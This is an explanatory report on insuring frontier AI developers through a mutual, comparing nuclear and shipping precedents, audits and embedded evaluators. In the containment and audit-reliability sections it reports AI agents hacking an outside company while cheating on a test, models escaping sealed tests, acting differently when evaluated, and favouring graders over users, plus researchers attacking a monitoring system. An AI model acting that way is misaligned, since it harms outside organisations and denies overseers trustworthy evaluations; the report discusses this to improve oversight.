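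INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, which a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

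INPO has since changed its methods, which it describes in its own part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It still visits plants about every two years and grades them from 1 to 5, but since 2014 it has also followed their operating data between visits, looking for early signs of decline. It gives weaker plants more attention. It has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, and it expected to borrow some 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. If a member ignores its findings, INPO goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership.

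Trout states that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. The oil spill commission described a slightly looser rule, under which an owner had to be an active member of INPO or else promptly tell NEIL that it had left and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No owner had ever left INPO, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

NEIL also charged lower premiums to the sites that INPO rated best. In 2011 NEIL could look at the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. By 2026 members had authorised INPO to give NEIL copies of its evaluation reports, which NEIL reviews for problems that could make a plant harder to insure.

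Avoiding shutdowns and keeping NEIL's cover were probably stronger incentives than the lower premium. A 20% discount on its 2006 policy would have saved the South Texas plant about $390,000. Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Losing NEIL's cover would be far more serious, because the owner could not buy the compulsory insurance anywhere else.

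INPO established its authority at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

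According to Trout, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC. Neither his account nor the commission's mentions NEIL. The change of management came more than three years after the first reports, and it was a public agency that stopped the reactor.

### Safety since 1979 and who deserves the credit

American nuclear plants have improved since Three Mile Island. A year after the accident, reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the industry had kept its capacity factor above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The capacity factor is the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it actually produces, so it measures reliability rather than safety, although good maintenance helps with both. The oil spill commission also cited more direct evidence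 of safety. Automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer, and what it called collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level.

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are too rare for this to prove much. If each of 100 reactors had a one-in-5,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still be about a 40% chance of no meltdown in the 47 years since 1979.

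It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. The presidential commission that told the industry to police itself also called for strict standards from the public regulator. The same accident led to both INPO and the compulsory on-site insurance. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

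Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on American reactors in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO made today's high levels of safety possible and that its inspections are much more intrusive than the NRC's. Although a regulator has little obvious reason to rate a private body above his own agency, Nieh's praise supports a policy he wants to carry out, because he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

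The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. It has also questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO shares each plant's results only with company executives and site managers. This secrecy may be part of the reason plant staff are frank with inspectors, but it also makes INPO's assessments hard for the public to check.

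People in the industry tend to attribute INPO's success to peer pressure. Michael Morris, who then chaired a utility that owned a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal that the involvement of chief executives was the key. The oil spill commission found something similar in the chemical industry, which set up a safety programme called Responsible Care after a leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The American trade association can expel companies that break the programme's rules, but studies suggest that its success has depended more on executives pressing one another to comply at meetings.

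NEIL therefore has a smaller role than "regulation by insurance" implies. Its main contribution seems to be making it hard for any plant owner to leave INPO. INPO finds the problems, other executives press for repairs, and the NRC can order a shutdown if that pressure fails. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. That description fits the evidence better than the claim that any one of them made the industry safe.

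### New reactor companies

INPO may struggle to keep its full membership, because dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor and most have never built one before. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Taking part in that programme does not make a company a member, and no advanced reactor company had joined INPO at that point.

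Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman backs, hoped to join the supplier programme within the year. Aalo Atomics did not want to commit until it understood how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Four others either did not reply or did not say whether they planned to join. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that these businesses will question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, especially because they have not yet seen how INPO makes plants more reliable.

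In July 2026 TerraPower, which is not one of the nine, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). It began building a plant in Wyoming in April and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Others may follow as they get closer to running reactors, since insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A company that has only designs has no plant to insure, so NEIL has no power over it.

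An AI mutual would face a more serious version of this problem. A reactor can't melt down until it is built, but a frontier model can cause harm during internal testing, before its developer has customers who might demand insurance.

The NRC's plan to inspect plants less often is also a concern. If the agency inspects less because INPO does its job well, then the next time a company ignores INPO's warnings, INPO will have less of the support it needed at Peach Bottom.

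### How shipowners share their liabilities

A protection and indemnity (P&I) club is a mutual that insures shipowners against claims from others, such as injured sailors, cargo owners and the victims of oil spills. In this respect it is closer to the proposed AI mutual than NEIL is. The twelve clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

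Each club is too small to pay for the worst accidents alone, so the clubs share large claims. The table shows the arrangement for the 2026/27 policy year, using figures from the UK P&I Club, its *Circular 22.25* and the International Group of P&I Clubs.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | The twelve clubs together, through a pool |
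| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, in three layers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" policy |

The clubs also own a captive insurer in Bermuda called Hydra, which reinsures the pool for the part of a claim above $30 million. Hydra keeps each club's money in a separate account. It also takes a share of some of the outside reinsurance, so that the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to commercial reinsurers.

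Suppose a tanker spills oil and the owner faces claims of $60 million. The owner's club pays the first $10 million. The pool covers the other $50 million, of which the clubs pay $20 million directly and Hydra pays $30 million. If the claims came to $2 billion, the club would still pay $10 million, the pool would pay $90 million, and the reinsurance layers would cover the remaining $1.9 billion.

Clubs can also call on their own members for more money, so an owner can end up paying for accidents on a competitor's ships. The pool extends this to owners in other clubs. In March 2024 a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The International Group mentioned this accident and a general rise in large claims when it explained the cost of the following year's reinsurance in *Reinsurance contract (GXL) structure for 2025/26 finalised* (2024).

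Sharing claims creates moral hazard among the clubs. A club could attract members by accepting badly maintained ships at low premiums, and the other clubs would pay most of any claim between $10 million and $100 million. The $10 million retention limits this temptation, because a club with careless members must pay the first $10 million of each large claim itself. The clubs have also agreed on rules for competing for members, and European competition authorities have examined those rules.

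Clubs also normally require a ship to hold a valid certificate from a classification society, which sets technical standards for hulls and machinery and surveys ships against them. A club can also send its own surveyor aboard and require the owner to repair defects. If the owner lets the certificate lapse or ignores the surveyor, the club may refuse to pay a claim. As in nuclear power, the mutual relies on a separate technical body for much of the inspection and uses the threat of losing cover to make owners cooperate.

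The clubs' effect on safety is as hard to isolate as NEIL's. The classification society, the country where the ship is registered and the ports it visits may all inspect the same vessel, so an improvement could come from any of them, or from better ships. Totals of large claims are a poor measure of how careful shipowners have become, because a handful of accidents can move them. The International Group reported that these totals were fairly low for two years from 2022/23, then returned to the higher level of 2019 to 2021.

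Skuld (2025), one of the clubs, told its members that the main reinsurance contract offers unlimited cover for all risks except malicious cyberattacks, Covid-19 and pandemics. Reinsurers restrict cover for such correlated losses even in an industry they know well, and an AI mutual would need reinsurance for losses of this type.

### How well the precedents fit AI

Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion because 95 reactors contribute. A mutual with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as equal members would need $3 billion from each to match it. The largest of them could afford that, but five members would spread losses poorly, and one bankruptcy would remove a fifth of the money.

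A small group does give each member a stronger reason to be careful and to watch the others. In the earlier example, the owner of the damaged reactor paid less than 1% of the harm it caused. In a mutual of five, each member would pay about 20% of any loss that fell on the group, including its own.

Disciplining members could still be harder for an AI mutual than it was in nuclear power. When the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant clashed with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the rest of the industry could do without that company. A mutual of five AI developers could not suspend a member so easily, because it would lose a fifth of its income and most of its claim to represent the industry.

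American nuclear plants stand on fixed sites and use a few known designs that have changed little, so INPO could spend years refining its standards. The oil spill commission said INPO's methods would need changes to work for offshore drilling, partly because drilling companies keep moving to new places and using new equipment. AI changes faster than drilling does, so an inspector who visited every two years would miss whole generations of models.

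INPO's move towards continuous monitoring is therefore a better guide for AI than its periodic visits. However, INPO's analysts know which changes in a reactor's data suggest trouble because they have decades of experience with similar plants. Researchers know much less about which measurements would warn of a dangerous AI system.

AI models are harder to inspect than ships or nuclear plants. A surveyor can walk around a ship and find rust, and a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can watch operators in a simulator. An AI developer can copy or modify a model in minutes and controls which versions an inspector sees. A model that behaves well in a test may also behave differently elsewhere.

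A nuclear accident that harms the public will usually wreck the reactor first. NEIL insures the reactor, so it has a financial reason to prevent these accidents even though it does not cover harm to the public. An AI system, however, could do enormous damage to other people while its developer's computers keep running normally. A mutual that covered only its members' own property would have no financial reason to prevent such an accident. An AI mutual would therefore have to insure its members' liability to outsiders, as the P&I clubs do, and this would work only if courts held developers liable.

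**A public regulator backs the mutual.** The NRC decides who may run a reactor, can shut plants down, and requires owners to carry the on-site insurance that gives NEIL leverage over them. INPO tells the NRC about any breach of federal rules that a company has failed to report itself. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and no law requires developers to buy catastrophe insurance, so a developer that disliked an AI mutual's standards could leave.

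The oil spill commission insisted that industry self-regulation can supplement government but not replace it, and gave two examples of what happens when it does replace government. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the second example, electric utilities defeated efforts to regulate coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

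Trout lists a constant threat of government action among the features that made INPO effective, along with peer pressure and the public trust that nuclear companies share. He suggests that AI policy could reproduce these features, but does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation of AI.

Nuclear utilities compete only in some places. INPO expects members not to use what they learn through it for competitive advantage, and it keeps each plant's results confidential. Shipowners compete much harder, yet they have long shared insurers through their clubs. But a club mainly needs to know whether a ship is sound and its crew competent, which reveals little about how the owner wins business.

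An inspector at an AI developer would need to see unreleased models and perhaps the methods used to train them, the information competitors most want. If AI developers followed INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other companies, Anthropic's engineers would, for example, inspect OpenAI. Independent inspectors would avoid that problem but might know less about the newest systems. The oil industry had similar worries. When Michael Bromwich led the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, he warned that companies might resist inspections that could expose confidential technology to one another.

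Nuclear companies did not cooperate closely at first either. Industry officials later recalled that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities founded INPO nine months after the accident, once they had seen how much one company's failure could cost them all.

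## Audits and safety standards as conditions of coverage

American nuclear plant owners stay in INPO partly because NEIL might drop them if they left. An AI mutual would similarly need to tie its policies to a safety standard. It could write the standard into the contract, have an auditor check whether a developer meets it, and financially penalize developers that don't. The mutual could impose the penalty when a developer applies for cover, when it sets the price, while the policy runs, after a claim, or at renewal.

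### How a contract turns a standard into an obligation

The insurer can refuse to admit any developer that has not passed an audit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* prefers audits to questionnaires because policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes on purpose. If every insurer requires the same audit certificate, none can win business by accepting developers the others turned away. But refusal hurts only developers that need coverage. No American law requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, and the richest can pay for quite large losses themselves. Refusing a careless developer also ends any influence the insurer might have had over it.

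Lower premiums give developers a reason to do more than the minimum required for coverage. According to the same report, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. If a mutual charged a developer $100 million a year and offered 40% off to the safest developers, a safeguard that cost $30 million a year would pay for itself by earning that discount. But the discount would not persuade a developer to delay a new model by a month for more testing if it expected the model to earn $200 million a month, and discounts can only reward safety work that an auditor can measure.

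During the policy term, the contract can require the developer to allow inspections by the insurer, report incidents promptly, and make repairs by set deadlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A company that fixes its faults keeps its certificate and its terms; otherwise, it pays a higher premium or loses its cover at renewal. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes annual policies that cover a developer's whole business. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model for anyone to download, or found capabilities beyond those already evaluated.

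The duty to report incidents is hard to enforce because the developer may be the only one who knows about them. If every report raises the premium, developers will report fewer incidents. The insurer can reduce this problem by charging more for a late or missing report than for the incident itself.

After a loss, the insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke a condition. Cyber insurers already dispute claims when a policyholder has misrepresented its certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard, or let it lapse. But much of this penalty can fall on the victims. For example, a developer with $4 billion in assets and $10 billion of cover might cause an accident that does $12 billion of harm. If the insurer pays its $10 billion, the developer pays the other $2 billion and the victims recover everything. If the insurer refuses because the developer missed a repair deadline,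 the victims can collect at most $4 billion, so the refusal costs the developer up to $2 billion more and the victims at least $8 billion.

A contract can avoid this by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover part of the money from the developer. For example, if the developer had missed a deadline, its retention could rise from $100 million to $1 billion. This would cost the developer an extra $900 million without reducing what the victims receive.

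Either way, the insurer must be able to prove the breach, and the developer holds most of the evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends that standards require companies to keep logs of what their systems did, and that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. But an insurer facing a $10 billion claim also has a strong reason to look for a broken condition, and developers will pay less for cover they expect to fail when they need it.

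At renewal, the insurer can raise the price, add conditions or decline to continue. It can do so without waiting for an accident or leaving victims of past harm unpaid. But non-renewal, like refusing admission, has less effect where no law, lender or customer requires insurance.

### AIUC-1 and the agents it covers

AIUC-1 is the existing standard closest to what an AI insurer would need. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, released it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. It contains more than 50 safeguards in six areas, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Outside testers examine a company's AI system every quarter, and the company must renew its certificate every year.

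Many of the requirements concern attacks on a deployed system. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists monitoring for prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to take over an AI system), real-time filtering of inputs, controls on administrator accounts, and safeguards that stop agents from acting beyond their authority. To limit false statements by AI systems, AIUC-1 also requires citations that users can see and filters that check answers against source material. A system must pass outside tests to earn the certificate.

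Other standards are less specific. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention false statements. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards against them, but it is voluntary and offers no certificate. This comparison comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author and two co-authors work for the company that sells AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than its rivals.

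AIUC-1 does not cover frontier training. According to the same report, the standard is for businesses that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A bank could use it to certify a customer service agent, but the certificate would not show a mutual how the developer trained the model, guarded it against theft or contained it during testing. The report mentions the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a possible standard for model developers, but leaves it aside because the report is about deployed agents. A mutual of frontier developers would therefore have to adapt another standard or write its own.

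### What an auditor could check at a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Its contributors include people from auditing organisations and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from more auditing. Auditors have obtained much better access since the paper appeared, so they can now inspect some parts of a developer's work.

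Security is the most familiar part of an audit. An auditor can check who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hire people to try to steal them. Cyber insurers already use similar tests.

Containment means keeping AI agents inside a sealed environment while developers test them. It became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An auditor can look for internet connections, check who approves exceptions, and have an agent try to escape. Containment is therefore a good condition of coverage, although a capable agent may find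 a way out that the auditor missed.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. An auditor can repeat the developer's tests and add new ones. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said the tests become less accurate as systems become more complex, particularly when several agents work together.

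Monitoring systems flag bad behaviour by AI agents working inside the company. Two outside researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A mutual could require OpenAI to fix such weaknesses by a set date and then have the same researchers attack the system again.

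An auditor can check incident reporting by comparing a developer's internal records with the incidents it has disclosed, but this could take a lot of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated that attack and had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

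An auditor can also check whether a developer's evidence supports its safety claims. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on using AI to automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and said the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

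A common inspector for rival developers also has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models produce as they work. These developers are four of the five companies that would probably belong to a mutual.

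### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Most outside evaluators used to test a model for a short time before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. It pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

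In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need the company's permission to publish.

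OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Auditors depend on employees talking frankly, so even a mistaken belief that OpenAI punishes this would make audits less informative.

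OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. The details come from ITPro, Mother Jones, UA.News, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and developer | What the assessor examines | Known terms |
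|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people; near-employee access; Anthropic cannot block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview and may withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
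| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings also published |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat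 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but says it does not meet the promise.

Even METR's access at Anthropic has limits. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Six people who must both read internal reports and design their own tests would have to leave much of the company's work unexamined.

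These arrangements are all voluntary, and each developer negotiates its own. A mutual could improve on this by putting the same terms in every member's policy. A member that narrowed an auditor's access would then break its insurance contract, not just a public promise.

### Laws on outside audits

Several American laws and bills would give outside audits legal force. Many rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI companies. Weil describes the main examples. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from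 liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

California's SB 813, as Weil describes it, would have offered a stronger reward by protecting developers from tort liability (the duty to pay damages for harm they cause) if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed that session but that similar proposals were likely to return.

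Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI bill before the end of the year, although OpenAI supported one bipartisan proposal in the House and was open to another in the Senate. President Trump strongly opposed mandatory limits on AI. The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside audits, but it is voluntary.

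A legal duty to undergo audits would help a mutual, because developers could not avoid inspection by leaving the mutual. A liability shield for certified developers could hurt it. If a certificate removes most claims against a developer, the mutual has little left to insure and little reason to do its own inspections.

Dean Ball, who proposed a similar shield in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the exchange is worthwhile. He argues that judges and juries are poorly equipped to settle technical questions that experts disagree on. Liability can also give developers a reason to keep quiet about a rare danger, so that they can later claim nobody could have foreseen it. His shield would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. When he wrote the proposal, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813, though he says he did not help draft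 any bill.

### How well audits measure the risk

An insurer that relies on audits needs a developer's systems to behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models act differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, METR raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

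The error in the premium could be large. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of situations of a certain kind, but can tell it is being tested in nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests the auditor would see about 10 failures instead of 100, and an insurer that trusted the result would charge about a tenth of the right premium. Running more tests would not help, because the model would recognise most of those as well.

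Rare failures are hard to measure even if a model behaves the same way everywhere. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, an auditor needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, in conditions that match real use. A catastrophe might depend on a combination of events that nobody thought to test.

Standards also go out of date. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between versions. Even successful safety standards have taken years to spread. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, investigated a device that cuts the power when faulty wiring sparks. It issued a standard for the device in 1996, but the American electrical code did not require the device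 until 1999.

AIUC-1 is revised quarterly, which keeps it closer to the technology but complicates a one-year policy. A contract tied to the version in force at signing may be three versions behind before it expires, while one tied to the current version requires the developer to accept rules it has not yet seen. Vague terms such as "best practice" go out of date more slowly but give an auditor little to check.

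Another danger is that developers will meet a standard without making their agents safer. A standard may require only that an agent have a safeguard, or it may require measuring how many attacks get past it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares these to checking whether a car has brakes and measuring its stopping distance. The measurement is more useful, but developers can train for a fixed test. Apollo Research reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user asked for. A high score may then reflect skill at the test more than safety.

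For these reasons, audits are better at showing whether a developer kept its promises than at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. An auditor can check whether a developer sealed a test environment, kept its logs and repaired a fault by the deadline, and a mutual can attach clear penalties to those duties. The mutual has much less basis for using an audit's safety rating of two developers' models to charge one developer half as much as the other.

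### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under most of the verification proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold securities could shop around for a favourable rating, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. Ball recognises the problem and would let the government revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, which would also remove the liability shield from every developer that used it. Weil replies that a government able to judge certifiers this well would have less need of them.

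Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, and it still depends on developers for future access.

Weil's remedy is to require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers. An insurer could employ specialists or hire an independent firm, and would lose money if they missed a danger. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones at risk. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers, so customers put less pressure on developers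 to make it safe.

Even if a mutual insurer pays the auditor, the auditor is not fully independent of the companies it inspects, because those companies own the insurer. Each member would have reason to want strict audits of the others, since it would share their losses. But all members would also save money if the auditor were lenient with everyone. Letting a reinsurer choose the auditor or see the full reports could counter this incentive, because the reinsurer would be risking its own money and the members would not own it.

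This works only up to the amount the insurer and reinsurer can lose. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the damages would far exceed what it could pay. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks premiums do not reflect.

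## How a mutual of frontier developers would work

Any insurer can demand audits, so the case for a mutual depends on whether developers who insure one another would enforce safety rules better than an outside insurer could.

Dattani and his co-authors, Trout and Rune Kvist, start from the weaknesses of the courts, which they describe as slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI. Most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, so no expert works out what went wrong or what the company should do differently. A mutual would enforce safety standards on its members, have them review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

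*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which the same three people wrote with more than thirty others, describes the mutual as a non-profit group captive in which frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes. One co-author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, though the report states that authorship does not commit anyone's employer.

Trout gives three reasons to expect mutuals to prevent more losses than shareholder-owned insurers. Members get back any surplus, so they benefit when the mutual spends money on preventing accidents. They also press one another to be careful. And because they know their industry, it is harder for one of them to mislead the insurer. He adds that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because firms choose to form mutuals, and those willing to share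 losses may have been more careful to begin with.

### Who would pay for a $10 billion accident

Suppose a mutual has five equal members. Each member pays the first $1 billion of its own loss, called its retention, and all five share the next $9 billion equally. If one member causes a $10 billion accident, it pays its $1 billion retention plus a fifth of the remaining $9 billion, or $2.8 billion. Each of the other four pays $1.8 billion.

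That gives members a strong reason to watch their competitors. If each developer had a 1% chance a year of such an accident, each rival would cost a member an expected $18 million a year. A member acting alone would not spend $30 million a year inspecting one rival, even if the inspections removed the risk entirely. But four members would together save $72 million a year, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of inspections through the mutual.

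Sharing losses also weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costing $60 million a year would eliminate a developer's 1% annual chance of a $10 billion accident. An uninsured developer that could pay the full $10 billion would save an expected $100 million a year, so it would take the precaution. As a member of the mutual, it would save only $28 million a year and would skip the precaution.

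There are several ways to restore the lost incentive:

- The mutual could make the precaution a condition of coverage. This works only if inspectors can check whether the developer has taken it.
- It could add a surcharge to the premium of any member that lacks the precaution. The surcharge would have to exceed $40 million a year, because the member owns a fifth of the mutual and would eventually get back a fifth of what it paid.
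- It could make the firm at fault repay the others after an accident. If the firm had to repay more than $3.2 billion, an accident would cost it over $6 billion in total, which is enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

Repayment has the advantage that only the accident needs to be observed, not the precaution beforehand. But the more the firm has to repay, the less insurance it really has, and it may go bankrupt before it has finished paying.

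The problem is worst for the richest members. A developer with only $3 billion to lose would save $30 million a year by taking the precaution without insurance, and $28 million as a member. Membership hardly changes its incentive to take the precaution, but removes most of that incentive for a company like Alphabet, which could pay for the whole accident itself.

### Members, money and votes

Trout would limit compulsory cover to a few developers at the very frontier. If smaller developers had to join, their required cover could depend on how much they do. The policies would cover specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and failures that spread through large numbers of AI agents. Ordinary product harm would be excluded, so the insurer's staff could concentrate on rare disasters.

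Trout suggests that each developer should carry at least about $2 billion of cover. He thinks commercial insurers, if they would cover such an unfamiliar risk at all, might charge more than 10% of the limit, or over $200 million a year. Five members paying $200 million each would give a mutual $1 billion in its first year, half of what it would need for one full claim. It would therefore need capital from its members at the start, the right to call on them for more money later, or both. Trout would also require the insurer to have a high financial rating, such as an A from AM Best. This would protect victims and help the insurer resist pressure from developers to charge too little.

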